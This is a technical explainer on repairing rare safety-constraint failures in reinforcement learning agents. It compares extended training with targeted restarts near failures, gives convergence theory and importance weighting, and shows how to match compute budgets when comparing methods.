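# Extended training versus targeted repair of safety failures in reinforcement learning agents

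## What extended training and targeted repair are

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Researchers have used this method to train agents that control robots, play Go and, more recently, use language models to carry out software and office tasks. Such an agent can earn almost all the available reward and still fail dangerously in a few rare situations. For example, a balancing robot may stay upright through a thousand trials but fall when it leans at one particular angle.

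Developers who discover a safety failure in an agent can respond in two ways. Extended training means running the same training for longer, in the hope that the failure disappears. Targeted repair means using what they know about the failure to correct it, for instance by letting the agent practice from the moments just before it. Repair requires developers to find the failures first, and practicing unusual situations can disrupt behavior that was fine.

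### How an agent learns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the standard vocabulary. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. In CartPole, a small benchmark in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. An action is the agent's choice in a state, here a push to one side. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which in CartPole is one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is its total reward, though many algorithms count later rewards slightly less.

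The policy is the rule, usually a neural network or a decision tree, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the numbers inside the policy so as to raise an objective, the average return over the episodes on which the agent trains:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\,[\,G(s_0,\pi)\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $G(s_0,\pi)$ is the return it collects from the starting state $s_0$, and $\rho_0$ is the starting-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. A starting state that is rare under $\rho_0$ has little effect on $J$, however badly the agent behaves there.

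Several of the experiments on this question use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO runs the current policy in the environment and records the results. It then makes several passes over those records in small batches, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the rest, with a limit on each update to discourage large changes. It then discards the records and collects new ones. This is called on-policy learning because the agent learns only from what its current policy does, so a state that the policy has stopped visiting contributes nothing to the next update. The policy also becomes less random during training, because the updates favor rewards it has already found. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization*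 warns that the policy can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves it although a better policy exists.

### Failing a constraint and scoring badly

A safety failure is a violation of a constraint stated beforehand. Some constraints forbid certain states. For CartPole, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) requires that for 200 steps the pole never lean more than about 12 degrees and the cart never leave its track. Other constraints require something to happen in time. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, *VESPA* requires the car to reach the goal within 200 steps. Constraints can also govern how an agent works, for example by capping its calls to an outside service.

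This is a different demand from a high average return, and the difference shows once both stand in one formula. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, write the task, for an environment without randomness, as

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\,G(s_0,\pi)\,] \quad \text{subject to: the run from } s_0 \text{ is safe for every } s_0 \in S_0$$

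where $S_0$ is the set of allowed starts. The part to maximize is an average, so many good episodes can outweigh a bad one. The constraint says "every", and a single bad start breaks it. König and colleagues give an extreme case. One of their CartPole policies had a near-maximal return, and among 100 million sampled starts they found 12 from which it violated the constraint. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in eight thousand of meeting such a start. The reward was not at fault, since it stopped at the very moment of the violation.

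An agent's reward is still evidence of how safe it is. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) put agents that had learned the video game Super Mario Bros. into dangerous situations and compared how often they lost a life with how much reward they earned. Across agents and stages of training the correlation was −0.7, so agents with more reward were usually safer. But among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the least. Average return is a poor guide to safety mainly when failures are rare.

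### Boundary states and the point of no return

Tappler and colleagues needed to define exactly what "just before the accident" means to build their dangerous situations. They start with unsafe states, in which the violation has already happened. A bad state is one from which every policy ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. For example, a game character that has run off a ledge with nothing to land on is in a bad state, even though it is still alive. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. The last step before the ledge is a boundary state because the character can still jump or stop.

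A search program finds these states by trying actions in the game one after another, backing up whenever a branch ends in an unsafe state, and continuing until it completes the level. The boundary states are the states on the successful route where it had to back up. The tests start the agent at these states and at states a few steps before and after them on that route. They do not start it in bad states, where no safe action is left, because its behavior there would reveal nothing about what it has learned.

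Training from a bad state can at most teach an agent to delay the violation, because every action there leads to the same one. Practice therefore has to begin in a failure-adjacent state, which is a state shortly before a failure from which some policy can still avoid it. This term is slightly broader than "boundary state" because the useful starting point may be several steps before the last chance to avoid the failure.

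König and colleagues use a verifier, a program that either proves a policy safe or returns the states in which it fails. When it reports a violation in CartPole, they trace it back ten steps and start training there. They chose ten after testing 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate policies. By the verifier's slightly cautious calculation, the current policy is heading for a violation from the states ten steps back. A better policy may avoid it, but the method does not prove that this is possible from every such state. In MountainCar, a failure shows up only when time runs out, and the mistake may lie anywhere in the episode, so they go back the full 200 steps, to the ordinary starting positions.

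### What a repair can change

Extended training is further training of an existing policy with the same reward and the same starting states. Targeted repair is also further training of an existing policy, but it uses knowledge of where the policy fails. Boetius and Leue add the condition that a repaired policy should be safe and still earn high returns, which excludes, for example, a delivery robot that avoids collisions by never leaving its charging station.

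The knowledge of failures that targeted repair uses can come from a verifier, a record of where the agent loses, or fuzz testing, in which a program generates many varied situations to look for crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzz testing methods with random testing and examined how useful the crashes were for making agents more robust. All three sources require computation or testing to find the failures, which extended training does not.

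A repair can act on the starting states, on the training data or on the reward.

Changing the starting states is the mildest intervention. König and colleagues replace the ordinary distribution with a mixture,

$$\rho_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,\rho_0 + p\,\rho_{\text{fail}}, \qquad p = 0.5,$$

so that half of the episodes begin in regions that lead to a violation and half begin as usual, which keeps the policy from forgetting what it could do. Each failure region gets the same share of practice whatever its size, and a tiny one no longer drowns in the average. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, do something similar in a long card game. Their program stores the random seed of a game and the actions that led to an intermediate state, replays them exactly, and lets the agent play on from there. A training episode that begins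 from a chosen intermediate state in this way is a restart.

Changing where episodes start changes the objective, even with the same reward, because the average is taken over different episodes. PPO corrects for small changes in the policy between collecting data and learning from it, but not for a change of starts. Chen and Xie therefore call a restart update a heuristic step toward winning complete games, and they have to measure whether it helps from ordinary starts.

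Repair through training data gives the agent examples of what it should have done. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a learned driving or control policy with a safety controller, a slower program that uses a model of the system to look several steps ahead. If the policy's action would leave no safe way to continue, the controller substitutes another. In the simplest version of the method, the pair runs for a while, and the policy then learns by imitation from all the actions taken, including the substitutes. The cycle repeats until the controller no longer has to intervene. This version does not use the original reward. Sometimes the controller finds no safe sequence of actions, and then it can only give a warning.

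The third possibility is to change the reward, most simply by subtracting a penalty from any episode that contains a violation. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, shows that a fixed penalty makes compliance the best strategy only if it exceeds the margin by which the best violating episode outscores the best compliant one. *RLVP* (2026) reports that a penalty of this type brought rule violations in language-model agents close to zero while task success stayed high.

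Of these interventions, only changing the starting states leaves the reward alone, so anyone comparing repair with extended training has to state which intervention the repair used. If a repair changes the starts and also adds a penalty, an improvement may be due to either. When König and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on CartPole, they added a reward of −100 at the first unsafe state, which the original training had not included. They did this both with and without the failure starts, so the difference between the two groups still isolates the effect of the starts. But the group without them also had a changed reward, so it did not receive extended training in the strict sense. On MountainCar they kept the standard reward.

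### Why more training might leave a failure in place

The simplest reason is that the agent hardly ever reaches the state. The CartPole policy with 12 known bad starts in 100 million would start from one of them about once in eight million ordinary episodes. A round of fine-tuning by König and colleagues lasts 100,000 steps, or about 500 full-length episodes, and would almost certainly not include one of these starts.

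An agent may also reach a state but almost never succeed from it, so training has few successes to reinforce. In an early measurement by Chen and Xie, one character's fights against the final act's boss took up 7% of the agent's decisions and accounted for 59% of its losses. That agent did sometimes win, but when an agent loses every attempt, all actions look equally bad.

Finally, the reward may encourage the violation. An agent rewarded for completing jobs has an incentive to exceed its permitted number of service calls if doing so lets it complete more of them. Shen built tasks with this property and found that further training on the reward made violations more frequent.

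These causes call for different repairs. If the agent fails in a state because it rarely encounters it, new starting states can provide the missing practice. They can also help when the state is too hard for the agent, provided some of them are close enough to the goal for the agent to reach it sometimes. Otherwise, it may need examples from a teacher. If the reward function rewards violations, new starting states won't help by themselves, because they only give the agent more practice at committing them.

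### The case for ordinary training

Extended training may still remove rare failures through generalization. A policy uses the same parameters, or the same branches of a decision tree, to choose actions in many states, so training on common situations can also change its behavior in situations that never came up in training.

A result from König and colleagues supports this. Their control runs on MountainCar kept the ordinary starting positions throughout, and 46 of 60 ended with a policy that the verifier proved safe from every allowed start, compared with 53 of 60 with the targeted starts. The allowed starts form a continuous range that no training run can sample completely, so the control policies must have generalized. Two details limit this evidence. The control runs still used the verifier to select which candidate policies to keep, so they used some information about safety. More importantly,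 the failures were common. At the outset, the verifier could prove only 55.7% of the starting regions safe, on average, and ordinary episodes would have repeatedly begun in the rest. A failure that occurs 12 times in 100 million starts is a much harder test of generalization.

Extended training also has the advantage of not requiring a list of failures. Targeted repair works on failures that somebody has already found, and there may be others. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that testing alone cannot rule out further failures. They also point out that a policy affects which states it encounters, so a repaired policy may reach states that the original never reached and no earlier search examined.

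## What theory predicts for rare failures

An invented example shows how little a rare failure matters to ordinary training. An agent normally earns a return of 500. In 1 of 10,000 episodes it comes to a failure-adjacent state where it has to choose between two actions. The safe action still leads to 500, and the other violates the constraint and leaves the agent with −100. The wrong choice costs 600 points, so an agent that always makes it loses, on average over all episodes,

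$$\frac{600}{10{,}000} = 0.06$$

points, or 0.012% of its return. Removing the failure completely would raise the objective by no more than that.

In 100,000 episodes of extended training, the agent would see this state about 10 times. If half of those episodes restarted there, it would see the state about 50,000 times. Restarts give about 5,000 times as much practice for the same number of episodes, not counting the search needed to find the state.

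### The speed of learning at a rare state

Let the policy's choice at the rare state depend on a single number $\theta$, its preference for the safe action, and assume that no other state uses this number. A logistic policy converts the preference into a failure probability

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

so that both actions are equally likely at $\theta = 0$ and failure becomes less likely as $\theta$ grows. Let $r$ be the probability that a training episode reaches the state and $L$ the return lost by failing there. The average return is then a constant minus $rLf$. Exact gradient ascent changes $\theta$ at a rate equal to the true slope of this average. Since the slope of $f$ with respect to $\theta$ is $-f(1-f)$, this gives

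$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = rL\,f(1-f), \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = -f(1-f)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -rL\,f^2(1-f)^2.$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training, measured as the number of updates multiplied by their step size. The failure probability $f$ enters twice. An agent that seldom fails has little left to gain, so $\theta$ changes slowly. When $f$ is small, a given change in $\theta$ also has little effect on $f$.

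For small $f$ the factor $(1-f)^2$ is close to 1, and $1/f$ then grows by $rL$ per unit of training. After long training the failure probability is therefore roughly

$$f \approx \frac{1}{rLt}.$$

Making failures ten times rarer takes about ten times as much training in total, and the probability never reaches zero. For an agent that starts at $f = 1/2$, the exact solution is

$$rLt = \frac{1}{f} - \frac{1}{1-f} + 2\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

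which gives the following amounts of training for the example:

| Failure probability at the rare state | Ordinary starts ($r = 1/10{,}000$) | Half of episodes restart there ($r \approx 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 221 | 0.044 |
| 1% | 1,803 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 16,880 | 3.4 |

Restarts raise $r$ by a factor of 5,000 and shorten all the times by the same factor. Making each update 5,000 times larger would not have the same effect, because the larger updates would also apply to the common states and disrupt the agent's behavior there.

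The equation is symmetric in $f$ and $1-f$, so training takes as long to undo a confident mistake as to build an equally confident success. An agent that starts out failing 99.9% of the time needs 16,880 units of ordinary training before it chooses the safe action half the time, but only 3.4 with restarts. If its failure probability is exactly 1, it never tries the safe action, so neither method teaches it anything. More generally, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that any nearly deterministic policy of this type has gradients close to zero. Policies tend to become less random as training goes on, so a long-trained agent may have this problem.

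Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the slow $1/t$ decline also holds for softmax policies, which extend the logistic rule to any number of actions. Their result assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate parameter for each action in each state, and exact gradients. They also proved that no better rate is possible for this method, apart from constant factors. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, makes learning exponentially fast, but the resulting policy still gives every action some probability.

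### Where the model breaks

The failure probability stays above zero only if the agent samples its actions from the policy. Developers often deploy agents that always take the most probable action instead. Such an agent stops failing at this state once $f$ drops below one half, so the important quantity is the training time needed to bring $f$ below that level when it starts near one.

Real training also has to estimate gradients from samples. With 10 visits in 100,000 episodes, most updates contain no information about the rare state, so progress comes in a few chance jumps. If the policy fails there 99.9% of the time, all ten visits will probably end in failure, and the agent will never see the safe action succeed. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an extreme example, a row of about 50 states in which two of the three actions lead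 away from the goal. An agent acting at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of its gradient is zero.

Better value estimates can reduce this difficulty. Temporal difference learning updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, so it need not wait for each episode's final outcome. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) measured its advantage over directly averaging outcomes when the quantity of interest depends on rare events. Their analysis covers policy evaluation but not how fast the policy would improve.

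Two common implementation choices change how $r$ and $L$ enter the equation. Adaptive optimizers divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter with steadily small gradients can move almost as fast as one with large gradients. This weakens the effect of a small $r$, but a rare state produces long runs of zero gradients with occasional spikes, which makes the effect of the rescaling harder to predict. Many PPO implementations also normalize advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behavior in the same state. These implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by the standard deviation. If one decision out of $n$ leads to the failure and the others all have equal advantages, the failure's normalized advantage is $-\sqrt{n-1}$ whether it loses 600 points or 6, so $L$ no longer matters in that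 idealized batch.

The most doubtful assumption is that no other state uses $\theta$, because it rules out generalization. Suppose that updates from common states push $\theta$ by a constant amount $c$ per unit of training:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = rL\,f(1-f) + c.$$

If $c$ is positive, the failure probability $f$ eventually falls exponentially, even if the agent never visits the state. The case for extended training depends on a push in this direction. If $c$ is negative, $f$ stops falling where the two pushes cancel, at roughly $|c|/(rL)$. With $c = -0.001$, $f$ levels off at about 1.7% under ordinary training and 0.0003% with restarts. A real push would not stay constant, but whether extended training can work depends largely on the push's direction, which only experiments can determine.

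The reach probability $r$ also changes during training. In a two-state example by Kakade and Langford, the agent at first spends 20% of its time in the second state. As it learns to do well in the first, it stays there longer, and the share of time it spends in the second falls to one ten-millionth. Learning in the second state nearly stops, and the average reward plateaus for a very long time. For a safety failure, a falling $r$ means fewer accidents, but the agent's bad response to the state remains, and a disturbance or a change in the environment could return the agent to that state.

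A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count less, further reduces the weight of late failures. The exact gradient multiplies the weight of a state reached at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$, which is about 0.13 at step 200 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Many practical algorithms omit this factor when they sample states. Under a smoothness assumption, *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) bounds the resulting error, and the bound shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

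### The starting distribution in general

Kakade and Langford attribute the difficulty to the objective, which barely changes when the agent improves in unlikely states, even if it needs those improvements to come close to its best possible return. They propose using a simulator to start training from states drawn from a restart distribution $\mu$, which covers the state space more evenly.

Their algorithm raises the average return from $\mu$ in small steps. In each round, a learning procedure proposes a policy that takes better actions in most of the states the agent visits. The algorithm estimates the gain, moves the current policy part of the way toward the proposal, and stops when the estimated gain is small. If even the best proposal would have an average advantage below $\varepsilon$, the shortfall from an optimal policy obeys

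$$V^{*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^{*}_{\rho}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)}.$$

In this formula, $V(\rho)$ is the average discounted return, rescaled to the range of a single reward, when starting states are drawn from $\rho$, the distribution developers choose for evaluation. The numerator $d^{*}_{\rho}(s)$ is the discounted share of time an optimal policy spends in state $s$ when it starts from $\rho$. The denominator is the same share for the trained policy when it starts from $\mu$. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, discounting, access to restarts, and a learning procedure whose proposals are nearly the best possible on average.

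The largest ratio measures how poorly training covers the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues use a simpler version with $\mu(s)$ itself in the denominator and call it the distribution mismatch coefficient.

What this bound implies about a rare failure depends on the choice of $\rho$. Suppose the developers judge the agent by its ordinary starts, and both the trained and the optimal policy reach the rare state once in 10,000 episodes. The ratio at that state is then 1, which gives no reason for concern. That is correct for ordinary starts, where the agent is only 0.06 points from the optimum. Now suppose they judge it by starts in the rare state, and it passes through that state at most once per training episode. The ratio there is at least 10,000 under ordinary training, but about 2 if half of the training episodes restart there. Because the bound depends on the largest ratio over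 all states, training also has to cover the states along the escape route.

One way to obtain coverage is to spread restarts evenly over all states. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the mismatch between the training distribution and another distribution is finite only if the training distribution includes every state the other does. With a uniform training distribution, the mismatch is no larger than the number of states. That bound helps in a small maze, but not for a robot whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing restarts using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, whereas targeted repair chooses them based on where the current policy fails.

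Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient ascent. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients, and a policy that stores the probability of every action in every state as a separate parameter. With a suitable step size, the best policy found in $T$ updates is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum if

$$T > \frac{64\,\gamma\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}\left(\max_s \frac{d^{*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)^{2}$$

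where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This is an upper limit, and actual training may be much faster. When all episodes start in one state and an optimal policy moves on to others, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Agarwal and colleagues show with a chain of states that this gap is real. A policy can be far from optimal on the chain while its gradient is exponentially small in the chain's length, even when a computer calculates the gradient exactly.

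For softmax policies, they prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimum in every state if training starts in every state with some positive probability and the step size is small enough. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. They leave open whether the result holds without the condition on starting states, because the visit probability scales down the learning rate at each state, just as $r$ does in the example. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly, has a comparable condition. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) notes that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in a finite problem if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that sees a state once in 10,000 episodes may satisfy such a condition and still need an impractical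 amount of training.

Good coverage does not guarantee fast learning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which softmax gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ takes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{2^{\Omega\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)}}$$

updates. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to", and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes rewards into account. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is reasonable, and the mismatch coefficient is moderate. Restarts from a state many decisions before the failure may therefore still leave the agent with a very slow problem.

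A different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, can remove the dependence on $r$ by rescaling each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy in the states it visits. In the logistic model, it divides the slope $rLf(1-f)$ by $rf(1-f)$, which leaves only $L$, so the failure probability falls exponentially. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, this method needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, whatever the mismatch coefficient. They assume a softmax policy with separate parameters and exact knowledge of the advantages in all reachable states, but an agent with ten visits has only a rough estimate of them. When they analyze fitted approximations instead of exact values, one of their bounds again contains a mismatch coefficient, multiplied by the approximation error. Even with this algorithm, an agent may need restarts to learn what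 its actions lead to.

### Importance weights

Developers can train an agent on rare situations more often without changing the average they optimize. They do this with importance weights, which multiply each sample by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator. In the example, suppose chance alone decides at the start of an episode whether the rare state occurs, and the simulator raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half. Each rare episode then gets a weight of 0.0002, and each ordinary episode a weight of almost 2. The 50,000 rare episodes together count as much as the 10 that would have occurred naturally.

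Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed this idea for events such as equipment failures or gusts of wind. They assume that the events occur independently of the agent's actions, and that their true probability is known and can be changed in the simulator. Their algorithm starts with a rare-event probability of one half and adjusts it according to how much the events contribute to the estimated value. They prove that the estimates for a fixed policy converge to the correct values when each state has its own estimate. The proof requires that the simulated probability stay away from 0 and 1, and that the environment settle into a single long-run pattern of states. For linear approximations, they prove that the estimates converge to the same ones that ordinary temporal difference learning would reach.

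The algorithm's test used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed on average once every four years, and the network had no spare routes, so a single failure cut off traffic. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days per link. Its value estimate settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary temporal difference learning fluctuated widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

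This setting differs from repairing an agent in two ways. Frank and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy and do not prove that an improving one will become safe. An agent's own actions also often determine whether it reaches a state close to failure, so the true probability changes with each update and the weights must change too.

Weights also keep the gradient small. With exact gradients, a correctly weighted restart run follows the same equation as extended training, with $r$ still at 1 in 10,000. The weighted run is less noisy because it makes 50,000 small corrections instead of 10 large ones. Developers get the logistic model's 5,000-fold speedup only if they leave the weights out.

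### The cost of leaving them out

Unweighted restarts change the objective, but this does no harm if the policy can choose its action separately in every state, because a single policy is then optimal from every start. Kakade and Langford warn that a restricted class of policies may not contain such a policy, so the best policy for the restarts may do poorly from the ordinary starts.

To see the conflict in the example, suppose that the agent cannot tell the rare state from a harmless one that occurs in all the other episodes. It has to act the same way in both. A cautious action avoids the failure but lowers the return by $c$ points in every episode. Caution raises the training average if

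$$c < 600 \times (\text{share of training episodes that include the rare state}).$$

Under ordinary training, the agent will give up at most 0.06 points to avoid the violation, so it will not learn caution that lowers its return by even 1 point. When half of the episodes restart in the rare state, the limit is 300 points. The agent then learns caution that lowers its return by 1 point, and its ordinary return falls from 499.94 to 499, which most developers would gladly accept for a safe agent. But it would also learn caution that lowers its return by 250 points, half of what it earns.

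Mixing in ordinary starts limits this distortion, and König and colleagues used a half-and-half mixture. Kakade and Langford also propose a mixture, but they do not prove how well it protects ordinary performance, and they note that an update cannot in general improve both averages at once. The new mix of episodes also affects the critic, the part of the program that predicts returns. König and colleagues discarded the old critic and trained a new one because the old one had learned from different data.

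A smaller share of restarts may be enough. If 1% of episodes restart in the rare state, the agent gets about 1,000 visits in 100,000 episodes, a hundred times as many as in ordinary training, and the most it will give up for caution drops to about 6 points. The developers also have to choose the right state, and the stage of a task with the most recorded losses is not always the one where practice would prevent the most losses.

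## How to match budgets when comparing the two

The 5,000-fold advantage of restarts in the invented example does not account for the work of finding the rare state and returning the simulator to it before each restart. An experiment that omits this work overstates the benefit of targeted repair.

To find out why one agent ends up safer than another, researchers need a matched control, a comparison run that has the same budget and procedure but lacks the one component being tested. Budgets can be measured in several ways, so a repair run may train its agent on the same number of decisions as the control and still use several times as much computation.

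### What to count

Optimizer samples are the agent's decisions that enter its learning updates. Simulator steps are all the environment steps that the computer calculates, whether or not the agent learns from them. In ordinary PPO training the two numbers are equal. Restarts drive them apart in simulators that cannot load a saved state, because the program has to replay the earlier actions of an episode to get back to the chosen point. If the replay takes $k$ steps and the agent then plays on for $m$ steps, each optimizer sample costs

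$$1+\frac{k}{m}$$

simulator steps. A restart 50 steps into an episode, with 50 steps of play after it, doubles the cost of a sample. A restart 500 steps in, with the same 50 steps of play, multiplies it by 11. A graph with optimizer samples on its horizontal axis would hide both increases. Chen and Xie's card-game program has this cost, whereas many physics simulators can set positions and speeds directly. Replayed steps are usually cheaper than training steps, since the program already knows the actions and does not have to run the policy, so running time is worth reporting as well.

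Targeted repair also has a search cost, the computation or testing spent on finding failures.

Matching budgets by episodes instead of steps can make a comparison very misleading. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes one agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal after 100. In the second episode the explorer looks like a much faster learner, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Restarts usually put the repair run at a disadvantage, because an episode that begins ten steps before a fall may end after ten steps, and an equal number of episodes would then give the repair run far less data than its control.

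Even equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal amounts of learning, because an algorithm can learn from the same step more than once. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic for 500 million environment steps each on *CRAX*, their benchmark of simulated robots that must obey safety limits. Soft actor-critic stores its experience and, in their setup, learned from each step 16 times on average. On one task its run took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO. A repair and its control should therefore make the same number of passes over their data, with the same batch size.

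### A worked ledger

Suppose developers want to repair an agent in a game that cannot load saved states. They first run 2 million simulator steps to test the agent in many situations and record where it fails. They then train it on 1 million optimizer samples. Half of these come from ordinary episodes and half from 10,000 restarts, each with 50 steps of play. Reaching a restart state takes 50 replayed steps on average, or 0.5 million in all. The repair uses 3.5 million simulator steps in total, and the agent learns from fewer than a third of them.

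The developers can compare it with extended training of three different lengths:

| Run | Optimizer samples | Replayed steps | Search steps | All simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | 1 million | 0.5 million | 2 million | 3.5 million |
| 1-million-step control | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| 1.5-million-step control | 1.5 million | 0 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| 3.5-million-step control | 3.5 million | 0 | 0 | 3.5 million |

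The 1-million-step control measures whether an agent learns more from a decision near a failure than from an ordinary one. The 1.5-million-step control measures the value of simulator time for developers who already have a list of failures. The 3.5-million-step control tests the whole procedure for developers who start with only the agent and the simulator.

The three comparisons can favor different methods. Suppose the repaired agent fails in 2% of tests near failures, and the controls fail in 9%, 6% and 1%, from shortest to longest. Practice near failures then reduced failures more per sample and per step of training time, but developers without a list of failures would have done better to continue ordinary training. A paper that reported only the 1-million-step control would be accurate about the value of the samples but misleading about the value of the whole procedure.

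Counting the whole search toward the repair's budget can also be too strict. Developers who need to know whether their agent is safe have to look for failures anyway, and if they would have run the same search as a test, the repair adds only 1.5 million steps. They may also use one list of failures to repair several agents, which works only if the agents fail in similar places. Split across four agents, the search adds 0.5 million steps to each repair, and the fair control for the whole procedure falls to 2 million steps per agent.

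The three controls have to be separate runs. Many PPO programs lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero over the length of a run. One million steps into a 3.5-million-step run, the learning rate is still high, so the agent at that point differs from one that has finished a 1-million-step run. For the same reason, extended training needs a new learning-rate schedule. If it continues at the old rate of nearly zero while the repair restarts at the full rate, it will learn almost nothing, and the repair will do better for a reason unrelated to where its episodes start.

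### The cost of preparation in SafeExplorer

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports most of the figures needed for such a budget comparison. Its method trains simulated robots to walk from scratch rather than repairing a finished policy, but like repair, it depends on substantial preparation. To reduce falls during training, a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region that the designers have chosen, and steers it back toward standing upright.

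The recovery policy needs training of its own. Daneshmand and colleagues did not include those steps in the budget of the main run, but they reported them and also recalculated the reduction in falls with the recovery policy's own falls included:

| Simulated robot | Main run (steps) | Recovery pre-training (steps) | Fewer falls than PPO, main run only | With pre-training falls included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
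| HalfCheetah | 8 million | 5 million | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 8 million | 3 million | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 16 million | 10 million | 21 times | 2.8 times |

Ant, a four-legged robot, fell 17,723 times during pre-training of the recovery policy, about 20 times as often as in the main run that followed. These totals include pre-training only up to the saved version that the researchers used. Including the later pre-training that they discarded lowers the three reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6 times. Reuse raises the reductions to 200, 29 and 18 times if the pre-training is spread over the 40 runs in their study that used a recovery policy.

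A control matched to the whole procedure, including pre-training, would give PPO 13 million steps on HalfCheetah, 11 million on Ant and 26 million on Go1. The longer runs could improve PPO's reward, but they would also add to its falls. A fair comparison therefore has to count the falls during pre-training when comparing falls, and the pre-training steps when comparing reward.

In SafeExplorer, too, the optimizer uses fewer samples than the simulator generates. On Ant, the recovery policy was in control for 27.6% of the steps in the main run. The method leaves those steps out of PPO's policy update, so the update used only about 5.8 million of the 8 million simulator steps. The excluded steps still helped train the critic, and the robot learned by imitating the successful recoveries.

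Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery policy for Ant was unreliable, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. They blame its reward, which penalizes the strong movements that the robot needs to regain its balance. Training the policy for longer on the same reward, an experiment they left for later, would help to test this explanation, because the failures should persist if the reward causes them.

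Tomilin and colleagues counted preparation toward the training budget when they tested whether agents could learn safety limits after ordinary training. An agent spent half of its steps learning the hardest version of a task without limits and the other half learning with them, while a control agent trained with the limits throughout. The two-stage agents did better than the controls on a walking task with hazards along the path. They had no advantage on a navigation task, and on a reaching task with a robot arm, every method but one exceeded the safety limit after the switch.

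### Violations during training

A test of the finished agent reveals nothing about how many accidents happened on the way. CRAX therefore has a measure of violation over the whole of training. Each task assigns costs to unsafe behavior, such as touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below a threshold $d = 25$. Cumulative violation is

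$$\text{CumViol}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C^{\pi}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

where $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training and $\hat C^{\pi}(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps. An agent with a cost of 75 during the first half of training and 20 during the second ends up safe. It exceeded the limit by 50 for half the time, or by 25 on average, so its cumulative violation is 1.

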